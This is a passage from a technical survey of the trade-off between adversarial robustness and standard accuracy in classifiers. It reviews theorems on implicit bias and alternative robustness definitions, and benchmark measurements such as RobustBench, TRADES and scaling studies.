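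Pr[ f(x) = g(x), and f(x + δ) ≠ g(x) for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and g(x + δ) = g(x) ]

In the example, the attacker may now move 0.05 only to points between 0 and 0.15, where the true classifier is always right.

If the reference classifier g is a Bayes classifier, the trade-off disappears by definition. g has zero adversarial risk, because its outputs always match its own, and it also has the lowest standard risk. This is true even in the task with alternating labels, where the attacker can flip every output of the Bayes classifier, because none of those flips counts as an error.

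The result depends on the choice of reference, as the model of Tsipras and colleagues shows. If the Bayes classifier is the reference, reversing the weak features nearly always changes the reference label, so the attack does not count. A person might ignore the weak features and judge by the strong feature alone. With that feature as the reference, the same attack leaves the label unchanged and causes the Bayes classifier to misclassify most inputs. The trade-off of about five percentage points then returns. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off remains whenever the reference is not a Bayes classifier.

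Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, make a similar change for models that output probabilities. Let p(x) be the true label probabilities at x, m(x) the model's, and D a measure of the difference between them. The two errors are averages over x of

usual robust error: max over x′ within ε of D( p(x), m(x′) )

self-consistent robust error: max over x′ within ε of D( p(x′), m(x′) )

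If the true probability of +1 is 60 per cent at x and 40 per cent at a neighbouring x′, the usual error penalises a model for correctly outputting 40 per cent at x′. The self-consistent error does not penalise this output, and it is zero for a model that outputs the true probabilities.

When D is a distance, the two errors differ by at most C, the average of the largest change in p within the budget. The self-consistent error is also at least C minus the usual one, so pushing the usual error below C makes the model too smooth. In a one-dimensional simulation with C at about 0.12, the self-consistent error started to rise at roughly that point.

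Nobody knows p(x′) for real images, so Pang and colleagues trained their networks on the usual robust error, replacing the standard loss with squared error. With a million generated images added to the training data, the networks ranked at or near the top of a public robustness benchmark. This result supports their choice of loss, but training still kept each image's label fixed when the image was perturbed.

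The appropriate definition depends on the task. If someone alters a photograph of a cat to resemble a dog and the task is to identify the animal, "cat" remains the right answer. A label-preserving definition suits tasks where the goal is to classify the altered input itself.

### Label-preserving attacks on learned classifiers

Excluding attacks that change the true label protects the Bayes classifier, but it may not protect a classifier that is almost as accurate. In an example based on a theorem of Suggala and colleagues, every feature has variance 1. A few features are relevant, with class means of length 3, and 10,000 are irrelevant. The Bayes classifier ignores the irrelevant features and is 99.87 per cent accurate. A classifier that also gives each irrelevant feature a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 is still 99.78 per cent accurate. However, an attacker who changes each irrelevant feature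 by 0.18 can reduce the second classifier's accuracy to 0.2 per cent without changing the Bayes label of any input.

Vilucchio and colleagues analysed how much of this vulnerability remains after training. Their attacks leave the true score w*·x unchanged, which is stricter than preserving the label, so their results are lower bounds for label-preserving attacks. For noiseless labels and an ℓ2 attacker, this restriction is equivalent to multiplying the attacker's budget by the sine of the angle between the learned weights w and w*. If the cosine is 0.95, the attacker does as much damage as an unrestricted one with 31 per cent of the budget.

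That reduction offers little protection in high dimensions. For inputs of typical length 1, a budget of order 1/√d is enough to change a substantial share of outputs unless w and w* are almost perfectly aligned. More examples per feature reduce the angle between them, but when the weights can take any value, even the best possible method leaves some angle at every fixed ratio of examples to features. There is no population trade-off here, because w* withstands all these attacks.

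### Ignoring rare perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, require a classifier to withstand most perturbations instead of all. They draw δ at random from the allowed perturbations, for instance uniformly, and count an input as an error only if more than a share ρ of them cause one:

Pr over (x, y) of [ Pr over δ of ( f(x + δ) ≠ y ) > ρ ]

They show that in high dimensions a classifier that is optimal in this sense can be as accurate as the Bayes classifier.

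Two of the earlier models show why. A random perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε spreads over d directions, so its component in any one direction has a standard deviation of only about ε/√d. For a linear classifier, 99 per cent of perturbations move an input towards the boundary by less than 2.33ε/√d. In the example with normal classes of 20 and 80 per cent and ε = 0.5, the Bayes threshold is 0.69, and the best linear classifiers are:

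| Perturbations to withstand | Threshold | Standard accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| All, in any dimension | 1.39 | 2.5 points |
| 99%, d = 100 | 0.78 | 0.06 points |
| 99%, d = 3,072 | 0.71 | 0.002 points |

In the linear regression example, the true weights θ* had to be shrunk to 0.73θ* to withstand every perturbation. With 3,072 features, shrinking them to only about 0.99θ* is enough to withstand 99 per cent of perturbations.

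Probabilistic robustness ignores rare perturbations, but those are the ones an attacker looks for. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier that averages 10,000 weak features withstands 99 per cent of random perturbations on 99.8 per cent of inputs, yet it classifies only 0.13 per cent of inputs correctly when an attacker chooses a perturbation of the same ℓ∞ size. Probabilistic robustness is therefore better suited to random disturbances than to deliberate attacks. Robey and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 their training method beat the alternatives by six percentage points when networks had to withstand 99 per cent of the perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget.

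They also found that the weaker requirement can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. But *Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning* (Raman et al., 2022) showed that for some classes of finite VC dimension, no proper method can learn even probabilistically robust classifiers.

### Randomised classifiers

A classifier can also choose its output at random, with probabilities that depend on the input. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, prove that if moving an input by ε changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most τ, then

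R_rob(f, ε) − R_std(f) ≤ τ

Adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to every input coordinate achieves this for any underlying classifier, with

τ = 1 − 2Q( ε/(2σ) ) against an ℓ2 attacker

Moving the input by ε shifts the distribution of the noisy input by the same amount. The probability of any event differs by at most τ between the original and shifted distributions, and applying a classifier cannot increase that difference. For ε = 0.5, τ is 38 per cent when σ = 0.5 and 20 per cent when σ = 1.

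The quantity τ limits only the boundary error, not the loss of standard accuracy from added noise, although Pinot and colleagues describe it as controlling the largest possible trade-off. For two equally large normal classes with means ±1 and variance 1, adding noise with σ = 0.5 to the midpoint classifier reduces its boundary error from 15.0 to 14.2 per cent, but raises its standard risk from 15.9 to 18.6 per cent and its robust risk from 30.9 to 32.7 per cent.

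On CIFAR-10, their noisy networks had a standard accuracy above 82 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent for ordinarily trained networks. The noisy networks had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 45 per cent at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

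## Training methods that select fragile networks when robust ones exist

Richardson and Weiss trained convolutional networks on synthetic images, and every network was accurate but fragile, even though the Bayes classifier for those images was both accurate and robust. A network usually has more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and the training method determines which one results. The method's tendency to favor some of these settings is called its implicit bias. Researchers first studied this bias to explain why large networks do well on new inputs, but it can also lead to fragile networks.

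### Clusters and a two-layer network

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved this for inputs that fall into k equally common clusters in d dimensions. All inputs in a cluster have the same label. The cluster means have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another, and each coordinate has independent normal noise with a standard deviation σ of at most 1. The classifier outputs the sign of a two-layer ReLU network,

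f(x) = v₁ · max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_m · max(0, w_m·x + b_m)

Each term is a neuron, which is active when w·x + b is positive.

A robust network of this form exists, with one neuron per cluster. Each neuron has w equal to 4/d times its cluster's mean, b = −2 and v equal to its cluster's label. At the centre of a cluster, w·x + b is 2 for that cluster's neuron and about −2 for all the others, so the others are inactive. With high probability, no ℓ2 attack of length √d/8 or less changes the output.

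Training leads to a different network. If each label has at least a fixed share of the clusters, an attack of order √(d/k) in length makes the trained network misclassify almost every input. The same attack works for all inputs with the same label and on every network that training can converge to.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, identified the network that gradient descent finds in a similar setting. The weights of each neuron approach a multiple of the sum of all cluster means with one label. Up to scale, the network approaches

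f(x) = max(0, s₊·x) − max(0, s₋·x)

where s₊ and s₋ are the sums of the means labelled +1 and −1, divided by d.

Suppose d = 10,000, k = 100 and σ = 1, with 50 exactly perpendicular clusters for each label. The averaging network then outputs 1 or −1 at every cluster centre. An attacker can shift the input by 1 along each of the 100 cluster directions, always against the true label. Each shift is 1 per cent of the length of a cluster mean and changes the output by 0.01, but together the shifts bring the output to zero. The attack has length √100 = 10, while the noise in an input typically has length 100.

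| Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 7 | ε = 13 | ε = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | practically 100% | 99.9% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| One neuron per cluster | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

The averaging network is fragile, but its standard accuracy is no higher than that of a robust network. So a fragile network produced by ordinary training is not, by itself, evidence of a population trade-off.

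### Why training merges the clusters

Frei and colleagues study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They build on a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about what happens once the average loss on the n training examples falls below 1/n. From then on, the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to one that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of the problem

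minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

where θ contains all the weights and offsets. Training therefore favours networks that fit the data with small weights. For a linear classifier, small weights mean that the boundary is far from the training examples, but this no longer holds for a network.

If we scale both networks in the numerical example to output 1 or −1 at the cluster centres, ½‖θ‖² is about 0.14 for the averaging network and about 100 for the one with a neuron per cluster. Sharing a neuron among 50 clusters takes much smaller weights than giving each cluster its own neuron and offset.

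Gradient flow need not reach the smallest possible weights, so the proof relies only on the optimality conditions. They require that, for some numbers λᵢ ≥ 0,

wⱼ = vⱼ · (sum of λᵢyᵢxᵢ over the examples on which neuron j is active)

bⱼ = vⱼ · (sum of λᵢyᵢ over the same examples)

The robust network cannot satisfy the second condition. Each of its neurons is active only on its own cluster, where yᵢ has the same sign as vⱼ, so the condition requires that the offset bⱼ not be negative. But the network needs an offset of −2 to keep each neuron inactive on the other clusters.

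The first condition explains why the trained network is fragile. Because the clusters are nearly perpendicular, the output on one cluster depends mostly on what that cluster's own examples contribute to the weights. Every cluster must therefore contribute a similar amount. The output at a typical input is of order 1. Moving the input along all k cluster directions at once changes the output at a rate of order √(k/d) per unit of length, so a move of length of order √(d/k) is enough to reverse the output's sign.

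The result holds for networks of any width, so this fragility does not come from a lack of parameters. It also holds for any starting weights, as long as training reaches the required loss. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) contains an earlier theorem that covers attacks on the training examples themselves. That theorem requires the examples to be nearly perpendicular, which limits their number to about d.

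More detailed labels can make the implicit bias of gradient descent favour robustness. Li and colleagues proved that if each training example is labelled with its cluster, gradient descent aligns each neuron with a single cluster mean. The resulting classifier withstands attacks with a length of order √d. Some fragile networks also fit the cluster labels perfectly, but gradient descent does not converge to them.

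It is unclear how detailed the labels would need to be for real images. CIFAR-10 already has ten labels, yet ordinary training on it produces fragile networks. Each class might contain many clusters.

### A different activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the clusters and the binary labels but changed the neurons. They rescaled the inputs so that the cluster means have length 1, removed the offsets and replaced each neuron with

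v · max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU neuron. For inputs of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ReLU output by the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights, raised to the power p − 1, so the output shrinks as their directions differ more. If 50 perpendicular clusters share a neuron equally, its weights have a cosine of 0.14 with each cluster mean, and p = 3 reduces its output at each mean by a factor of 50.

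This removes the advantage of sharing. To output 1 at all 50 means, a single shared neuron needs ½‖θ‖² = 50^(p/2), while 50 separate neurons need a total of 50. Sharing therefore needs smaller weights at p = 1 (about 7 versus 50), the same total at p = 2, and larger weights at p = 3 (about 354 versus 50).

Min and Vidal explain the change by what happens early in training. If the initial weights are very small, neurons first change direction and later grow. With p = 1, all the cluster means on which a neuron is active affect its direction equally, so a neuron with positive v turns towards the average of the means labelled +1. With p = 3 or more, the nearest mean has the strongest effect, and the neuron tends to align with that cluster alone.

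The higher power also suppresses small inputs, as offsets would if the network had them. Suppose an attacker spreads a change of length 0.5 evenly over the 50 directions with the opposite label, giving each of their neurons an input of 0.07. With p = 1, the outputs of these neurons add up to 3.5, which outweighs the correct neuron's output of 1, but with p = 3 they add up to only 0.018.

A network with one neuron per cluster and p of at least 2 withstands attacks of length up to about √2/2, or 0.71, compared with 1/√k for the averaging network. On the scale of the numerical example, these lengths are 71 and 10. No classifier can withstand attacks much longer than 0.71, because perpendicular means of length 1 are √2 apart.

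In 2024 it was still a conjecture that training finds these two networks, supported by experiments and a theorem about the early phase. The result of Li and colleagues settled the ReLU case in their setting. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, then proved that training with p > 2 finds a nearly optimal robust classifier without any adversarial examples. The three theorems differ in more than the activation function:

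| Assumption | Frei and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Min and Vidal (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | ReLU with offsets | ReLU with offsets, v fixed | power p > 2, no offsets |
| Cluster means | nearly perpendicular | exactly perpendicular | exactly perpendicular |
| Typical length of the noise | at most that of the means | equal to that of the means | much smaller than that of the means |
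| Training loss | logistic or exponential | logistic | squared error |
| Starting weights | any that lead to a small loss | small and random | small, with neurons near every cluster |
| Trained network | fragile | fragile | robust |

The starting condition in the last column requires that, for each cluster, some neuron already be closer in angle to that cluster's mean than to any other mean with the same label, by a margin that does not shrink as the dimension grows. Random starting weights in d dimensions typically give margins of order 1/√d at most, so they usually fail this condition when d is large. In Min and Vidal's experiments, training from random weights still found the robust classifier, but the proof does not cover that case.

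They also showed that the Bayes classifier for these clusters is nearly optimal under attack. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest mean, apart from a small correction. The task therefore has almost no trade-off between robustness and accuracy at the population level, and whether the network is robust depends on its neurons and how it is trained.

### Linear transformers that learn from examples in their input

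In the linear transformers Kumano studied, the difference between ordinary and adversarial training has another cause. An attacker may change the input to be classified, but not the N labelled examples of the task that accompany it. The network's parameters stay fixed. Each task has two equally common, normally distributed classes with opposite means. The tasks are rotated copies of one another, so the network has to infer the rotation from the examples.

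For a task with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the Bayes classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ and the optimal robust classifier has weights (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ. The constant τ grows with the ℓ2 budget ε, which must be smaller than the length of μ. With many examples, one layer can compute a multiple of μ from the average of yx. Each further layer can multiply by Σ again, so L layers can combine μ, Σμ, …, Σ^(L−1)μ.

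The number of layers needed depends on r, the number of different variances among the directions that carry information about the label. For uncorrelated features, these directions are the features with a nonzero mean. A network with at least r layers can represent the optimal robust classifier for every rotation. Adversarial training on T tasks with N examples each brings the network's robust risk to within order 1/√T + 1/N of the lowest possible, so getting close to that minimum requires many tasks and many examples per task.

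Kumano's Theorem E.1 gives the conditions under which this robustness lowers standard accuracy, even with unlimited tasks and examples. Accuracy is unaffected if r = 1 and always falls if r is at least 2 and ε is positive. This is because adding τ to a variance λ divides the weight in that direction by 1 + τ/λ. If there is only one variance, all the weights shrink by the same factor and the boundary doesn't move. With two different variances, the weight on the less noisy direction shrinks more, so the boundary turns away from the Bayes boundary.

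Two features and a budget of ε = 1 are enough to show each case:

| Means of the two features | Variances | r | Standard accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 | none |
| 1.41 and 0 | 2 and 0.2 | 1 | none |
| 1 and 1 | 2 and 1.9 | 2 | 0.004 points |
| 1 and 1 | 2 and 0.2 | 2 | 2.8 points |

In the second row the variances differ, but only one feature carries information. The third row shows that the condition indicates whether there is a loss but not how large it is. Variances in real data are almost never exactly equal, so in practice the size of the loss matters more than whether there is one.

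Ordinary training fails to reach the lowest robust risk in exactly the cases where adversarial training loses standard accuracy. It finds the Bayes classifier, which falls short of the best possible robustness only because the task has a population-level trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The cluster model, by contrast, has almost no such trade-off, and the fragility comes from the training method.

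These theorems assume that training finds the parameters with the lowest loss. Kumano proved that gradient flow finds them only for two layers and r of at most 2, when training adjusts a single matrix in the last layer.

### Distance from deployed networks

None of these theorems covers the kinds of networks used in practice. Deployed image classifiers have many layers, and the transformers behind language models use softmax attention, a nonlinear operation that linear transformers leave out.

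The conditions on the data are also strict. With σ = 1 and ten perpendicular clusters, the assumptions of Frei and colleagues hold only above about 51 million dimensions. In the example with 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters, they would hold only if σ were below about 0.0025. The accuracies in that example come from a direct calculation for the two networks, not from the theorem. Li and colleagues require d to be at least of order k¹⁰. These requirements may be partly due to the methods of proof, and Frei and colleagues conjecture that their result holds for many more clusters than they can prove.

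In their model, as in real deep networks, a single perturbation can fool a network on many inputs and also fool other networks. The model of Tsipras and colleagues has this property too, so the property is not specific evidence that real networks average clusters.

Kumano's tasks all have the same means and variances apart from a rotation, whereas a pretrained model would face new tasks that differ in many other ways. Six-layer transformers with softmax attention showed a similar trade-off on image tasks, but Kumano notes that the approach's practical value at the scale of modern pretraining is still unknown.

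## What measurements on deep networks show

No theorem yet predicts how much accuracy a deployed network must lose to become robust, so researchers measure the drop and run experiments to find its causes.

### The gap in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, tests each network with AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, one of which works without gradients, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail. The resulting figure can still be too high, so RobustBench also accepts evaluations with attacks designed for a particular network.

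In July 2026, Bunzel compared the leaderboard's entries, the newest of which dated from 2024, with the best ordinary networks. Two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, have higher standard accuracy than the leaderboard's most robust entries. Wu, Song and colleagues trained one for CIFAR-10 (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). Wang, Li and colleagues trained the other, which has a billion parameters, on more than a billion images from the web and tested it on ImageNet (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024). The notes to their published code give its standard accuracy as 83.9 per cent.

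| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best ordinary network | 99.5% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Most robust on RobustBench | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best ordinary network | 91.0% | not reported |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Most robust on RobustBench | 78.8% | 62.1% |
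| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Ordinary networks usually have robust accuracy close to zero at these budgets. The two transformers' standard accuracy is 3.7 points below that of the best ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 points below on ImageNet, but these gaps also reflect differences in architecture, training data and computing power.

Comparing networks with the same architecture removes one of these differences. In such comparisons, Bunzel's average gap against an ℓ∞ attacker is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so its larger gap could come from having fewer images per class or from classes that are more alike.

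The robust and ordinary networks were still trained differently. Many of the robust CIFAR-10 networks learned from extra images, while the ordinary ImageNet networks followed an older training recipe. One adversarially trained ImageNet network scores 0.4 points higher than its ordinary counterpart. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) compared both kinds of training on three transformers. Ordinary training gave 80.4 to 82.7 per cent standard accuracy on ImageNet, about ten points more than adversarial training.

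Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. All 18 were trained in the ordinary way, so the comparison does not measure how much accuracy a network loses when it is made robust.

### What the weight in TRADES controls

TRADES, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, has an explicit setting for the balance between the two goals. For two classes, the network outputs a score f(x) whose sign is the label, and training minimises the average of

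φ(y f(x)) + max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of φ( f(x) f(x + δ) / λ )

Here φ is a loss that is large for negative values, such as the hinge loss. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second compares the scores before and after the attack, without using the true label. It is large whenever an allowed perturbation changes the output, even if the original output was wrong. TRADES therefore penalises a smooth stand-in for N_ε(f), the probability that some allowed perturbation changes the output. This probability is never smaller than the boundary error.

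With the hinge loss, Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 becomes

R_rob(f, ε) − R_std(f_Bayes) ≤ excess hinge loss of f + average of the second term

where the excess is over the lowest achievable hinge loss. The proof bounds the two parts of robust risk separately. The excess hinge loss is at least the excess standard risk over the Bayes classifier. If an attack can change the output, then f(x) f(x + δ) is zero or negative for some δ, so the second term is at least 1 for that input.

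A small λ gives the second term more influence. In the task with alternating labels, the solution approaches the constant classifier as λ goes to zero and the Bayes classifier as λ grows. Later versions of TRADES multiply the second term by a weight β, so a larger β puts more emphasis on robustness.

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues reported about 57 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with at most 47 per cent for earlier defences. Wu and colleagues varied β for a transformer trained with 50 million generated images:

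| Weight β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.2% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 71.1% |
| 5 | 93.4% | 71.0% |
| 6 | 93.1% | 70.7% |

Raising the weight from 2 to 3 is the only step that trades accuracy on unmodified images for accuracy under attack, and it gains nine correctly classified images out of 10,000 under attack. Raising it above 3 lowers both accuracies. The best weight also depends on the network, since earlier work found 5 to be best for WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks.

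Strengthening the attack used in training lowers standard accuracy and raises robustness by more nearly equal amounts. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of attack steps in the last stage of training from one to three, a smaller transformer's standard accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.0 to 73.0 per cent, and its accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 50.6 to 52.5 per cent.

*RobustART* (2021) reports that adversarial training with a small perturbation budget, 0.5/255, made transformers more accurate on unaltered images and convolutional networks less accurate. A population trade-off is the same for every architecture, so it cannot explain this difference.

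### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the patterns that fool a network also help to classify ordinary images. They chose a random target class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinarily trained network output that class, and relabelled the image as the target class. Most of the resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person, because a dog labelled "cat" still looks like a dog.

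A new network trained on this set correctly classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered test images, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Because the targets were random, the network could not have learned the classes from the visible content of the training images, so it must have learned them mainly from the small alterations.

In the random version, the alterations may also have shifted the robust features slightly towards the target, which could explain part of the result. In a second version, the target was always the next class in a fixed order, so every dog was labelled "frog". A network that relied on visible content would also call dogs frogs in the test and would almost never be right. The new network was right 43.7 per cent of the time.

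They also built a training set that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4 per cent standard accuracy and 21.9 per cent robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The same training on the original images gave 95.3 per cent standard accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Changing only the training data therefore made a network partly robust.

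These experiments support a central assumption of Tsipras and colleagues' model, that real data contain non-robust features. A trade-off also requires those features to carry information about the label that the robust features lack, which the experiments do not show.

### Features that share directions

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes fragility to superposition, which means storing more features in a layer than it has dimensions. A layer with 20 units has only 20 perpendicular directions, so if it stores 100 features, some of their directions must overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others.

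This interference stays small when few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many. Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. Activating each of those by 0.1 changes the target by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks and varied how often each feature was present. When features were rarer, the networks stored more of them and an attack generally did more damage. However, networks were less vulnerable when they stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of stored features. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much overlap between features as the robust one.

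Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for ResNet-18, a standard image network. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a few features at a time, on versions of the network with different levels of robustness. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust versions, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. But a robust network that no longer uses fragile features also has fewer features to store, so the result fits the explanation of Ilyas and colleagues equally well.

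Gorton and Lewis explain the experiment with wrong labels by arguing that an attack activates useful features through their overlaps. Because a new network learned from the alterations, their explanation holds only if separately trained networks store features with similar overlaps.

If superposition causes the accuracy loss, the trade-off comes from the function class, because a robust network of fixed size can store fewer features, while a larger one could store them all without overlap. Gorton and Lewis can't yet change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they have not directly tested whether superposition causes the loss.

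### Confident outputs on noise

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studies the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, including images that no camera would produce. To sample from this set, they started with random noise and changed it until the network gave the class a probability above 90 per cent. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while photographs of one class vary in about 10. Both counts are based on how evenly the variance is spread over directions.

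Across 18 networks, the set of images that a network assigns to a class had fewer dimensions when robust accuracy was higher, down to about 250 for the most robust network. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a high-dimensional set lies close to every image, so a small change can move any image into the wrong class. In their simplified model, the squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set gains dimensions. Even the lower figure corresponds to a distance of about 7, while an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most about 1.7.

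Some of the fall in dimension may reflect robust networks' lower confidence. They typically give a probability of only 60 to 70 per cent even to photographs they classify correctly, so a threshold of 90 per cent selects more extreme images for them than for ordinary networks.

Nearly all the images found this way look like noise, so a network could stop assigning them to classes without losing standard accuracy. In this respect they resemble the random weights in Suggala and colleagues' model, which helped an attacker but had no effect on the data.

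### More images and larger networks

Generated images have raised both accuracies at once. Wu and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and measured accuracy under a 40-step attack that is somewhat weaker than AutoAttack:

| Share of generated images | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| Half | 93.3% | 71.3% |
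| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| All | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The generator was trained on the CIFAR-10 training photographs, so the gain did not require new ones. Some of the 17-point rise in standard accuracy is specific to transformers, which overfit small datasets badly. Convolutional networks lose less accuracy without generated images.

Larger networks and longer training also improve both accuracies. A larger transformer raised standard accuracy from 94.4 to 94.8 per cent and robust accuracy from 71.3 to 72.2 per cent with the same number of passes through the data. Training it five times as long gave the 95.8 and 75.0 per cent in the first table.

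Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far this could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. For a given quality, they modelled the loss under attack as

A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E remains. Better images lower both B and E.

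They used the fitted formula to choose the sizes of new networks. One with 79 million parameters had a robust accuracy of 71.6 per cent, almost one percentage point higher than an earlier network that had 267 million parameters and took the same amount of compute to train. Their best network reached 93.7 per cent standard accuracy and 73.7 per cent robust accuracy.

Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90 per cent. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. This prediction extends far beyond the data and assumes WideResNets trained with TRADES. Later progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow, as expected. The leading model on RobustBench has the same architecture as the study's best network and gained 1.6 points of robust accuracy from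 a processing step after training. The transformer of Wu and colleagues gained 1.3 points of robust accuracy and 2.1 points of standard accuracy.

Scale brought a larger improvement on ImageNet, where Wang and colleagues raised the best robust accuracy by 11.4 percentage points. To reduce the compute needed, they trained mostly on small images with weak attacks, then used full-size images and stronger attacks for a short final stage. Their network also reached 70.4 per cent robust accuracy against an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 2, although they had trained it only against ℓ∞ attacks.

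The experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Bartoldson and colleagues show that adversarial training benefits from more data. Neither group trained an ordinary network on the same generated images, so their experiments don't show how much of the gap to ordinary training would remain. In the robust self-training experiments, where both kinds of network had the same extra images, a gap of 4.6 points remained.

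### Mixtures and protected regions

Another approach combines an ordinary network with a robust one by averaging the probabilities they give to each class. Let the robust network have weight a and the ordinary one weight 1 − a. An attacker can at worst make the ordinary network certain of a wrong class, which shifts the average by at most 1 − a. The mixture still outputs the right class if, under every allowed attack, the robust network's probability for it exceeds that of every other class by more than

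(1 − a)/a

When the robust network's weight in the mixture is a = 0.6, the required lead is 0.67, and when a = 0.5, no lead is large enough. On unaltered images, the more accurate ordinary network determines the prediction when the robust network has low confidence. The mixture therefore works best if the robust network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

Such a mixture has the highest standard accuracy, 95.2 per cent, of the CIFAR-10 networks that RobustBench lists for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Bunzel attributes this result to MixedNUTS, while HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10* lists the same figure under an earlier method, adaptive smoothing, with 68.1 per cent robust accuracy. The transformer of Wu and colleagues has since exceeded both accuracies without a second network.

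Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, changed the attack used in training. They left the most important pixels of each image unaltered, so that the network could keep learning from fragile but useful features there. To find these pixels automatically, they took the smallest set that accounted for half of a trained network's total sensitivity to the image. In the tests, the attacker could change every pixel. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack gave these results:

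| Training | Standard accuracy | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 83.9% | 80.1% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 45.5% |
| Adversarial, important pixels protected | 86.1% | 81.3% | 75.7% | 63.0% | 36.5% |

The method improves accuracy on unaltered images and against the weakest attack, but lowers it by nine points at the usual budget of 8/255. Training with a smaller budget could have a similar effect, but Redgrave and Czajka did not test this.

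With ResNet-18, protecting the pixels raised standard accuracy from 74.4 to 82.3 per cent and robust accuracy at 8/255 from 28.4 to 35.1 per cent. But the baseline was weak. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.5 per cent robust accuracy for adversarial training of the same architecture at the same budget, under a different strong attack.

Redgrave and Czajka also classified photographs of 200 bird species, in which people had outlined the birds. With one of their two networks, protecting the outlined birds gave 52.3 per cent standard accuracy and 5.0 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255. Protecting the automatically chosen pixels instead gave 57.2 per cent standard and 1.6 per cent robust accuracy. Those pixels included background objects such as feeders, which can help identify a species.

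*Robust Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that achieved both higher standard accuracy and higher robust accuracy than the methods it builds on, on three image datasets. Such improvements show that the earlier methods had not reached the Pareto frontier.

### Attacked images that people misread

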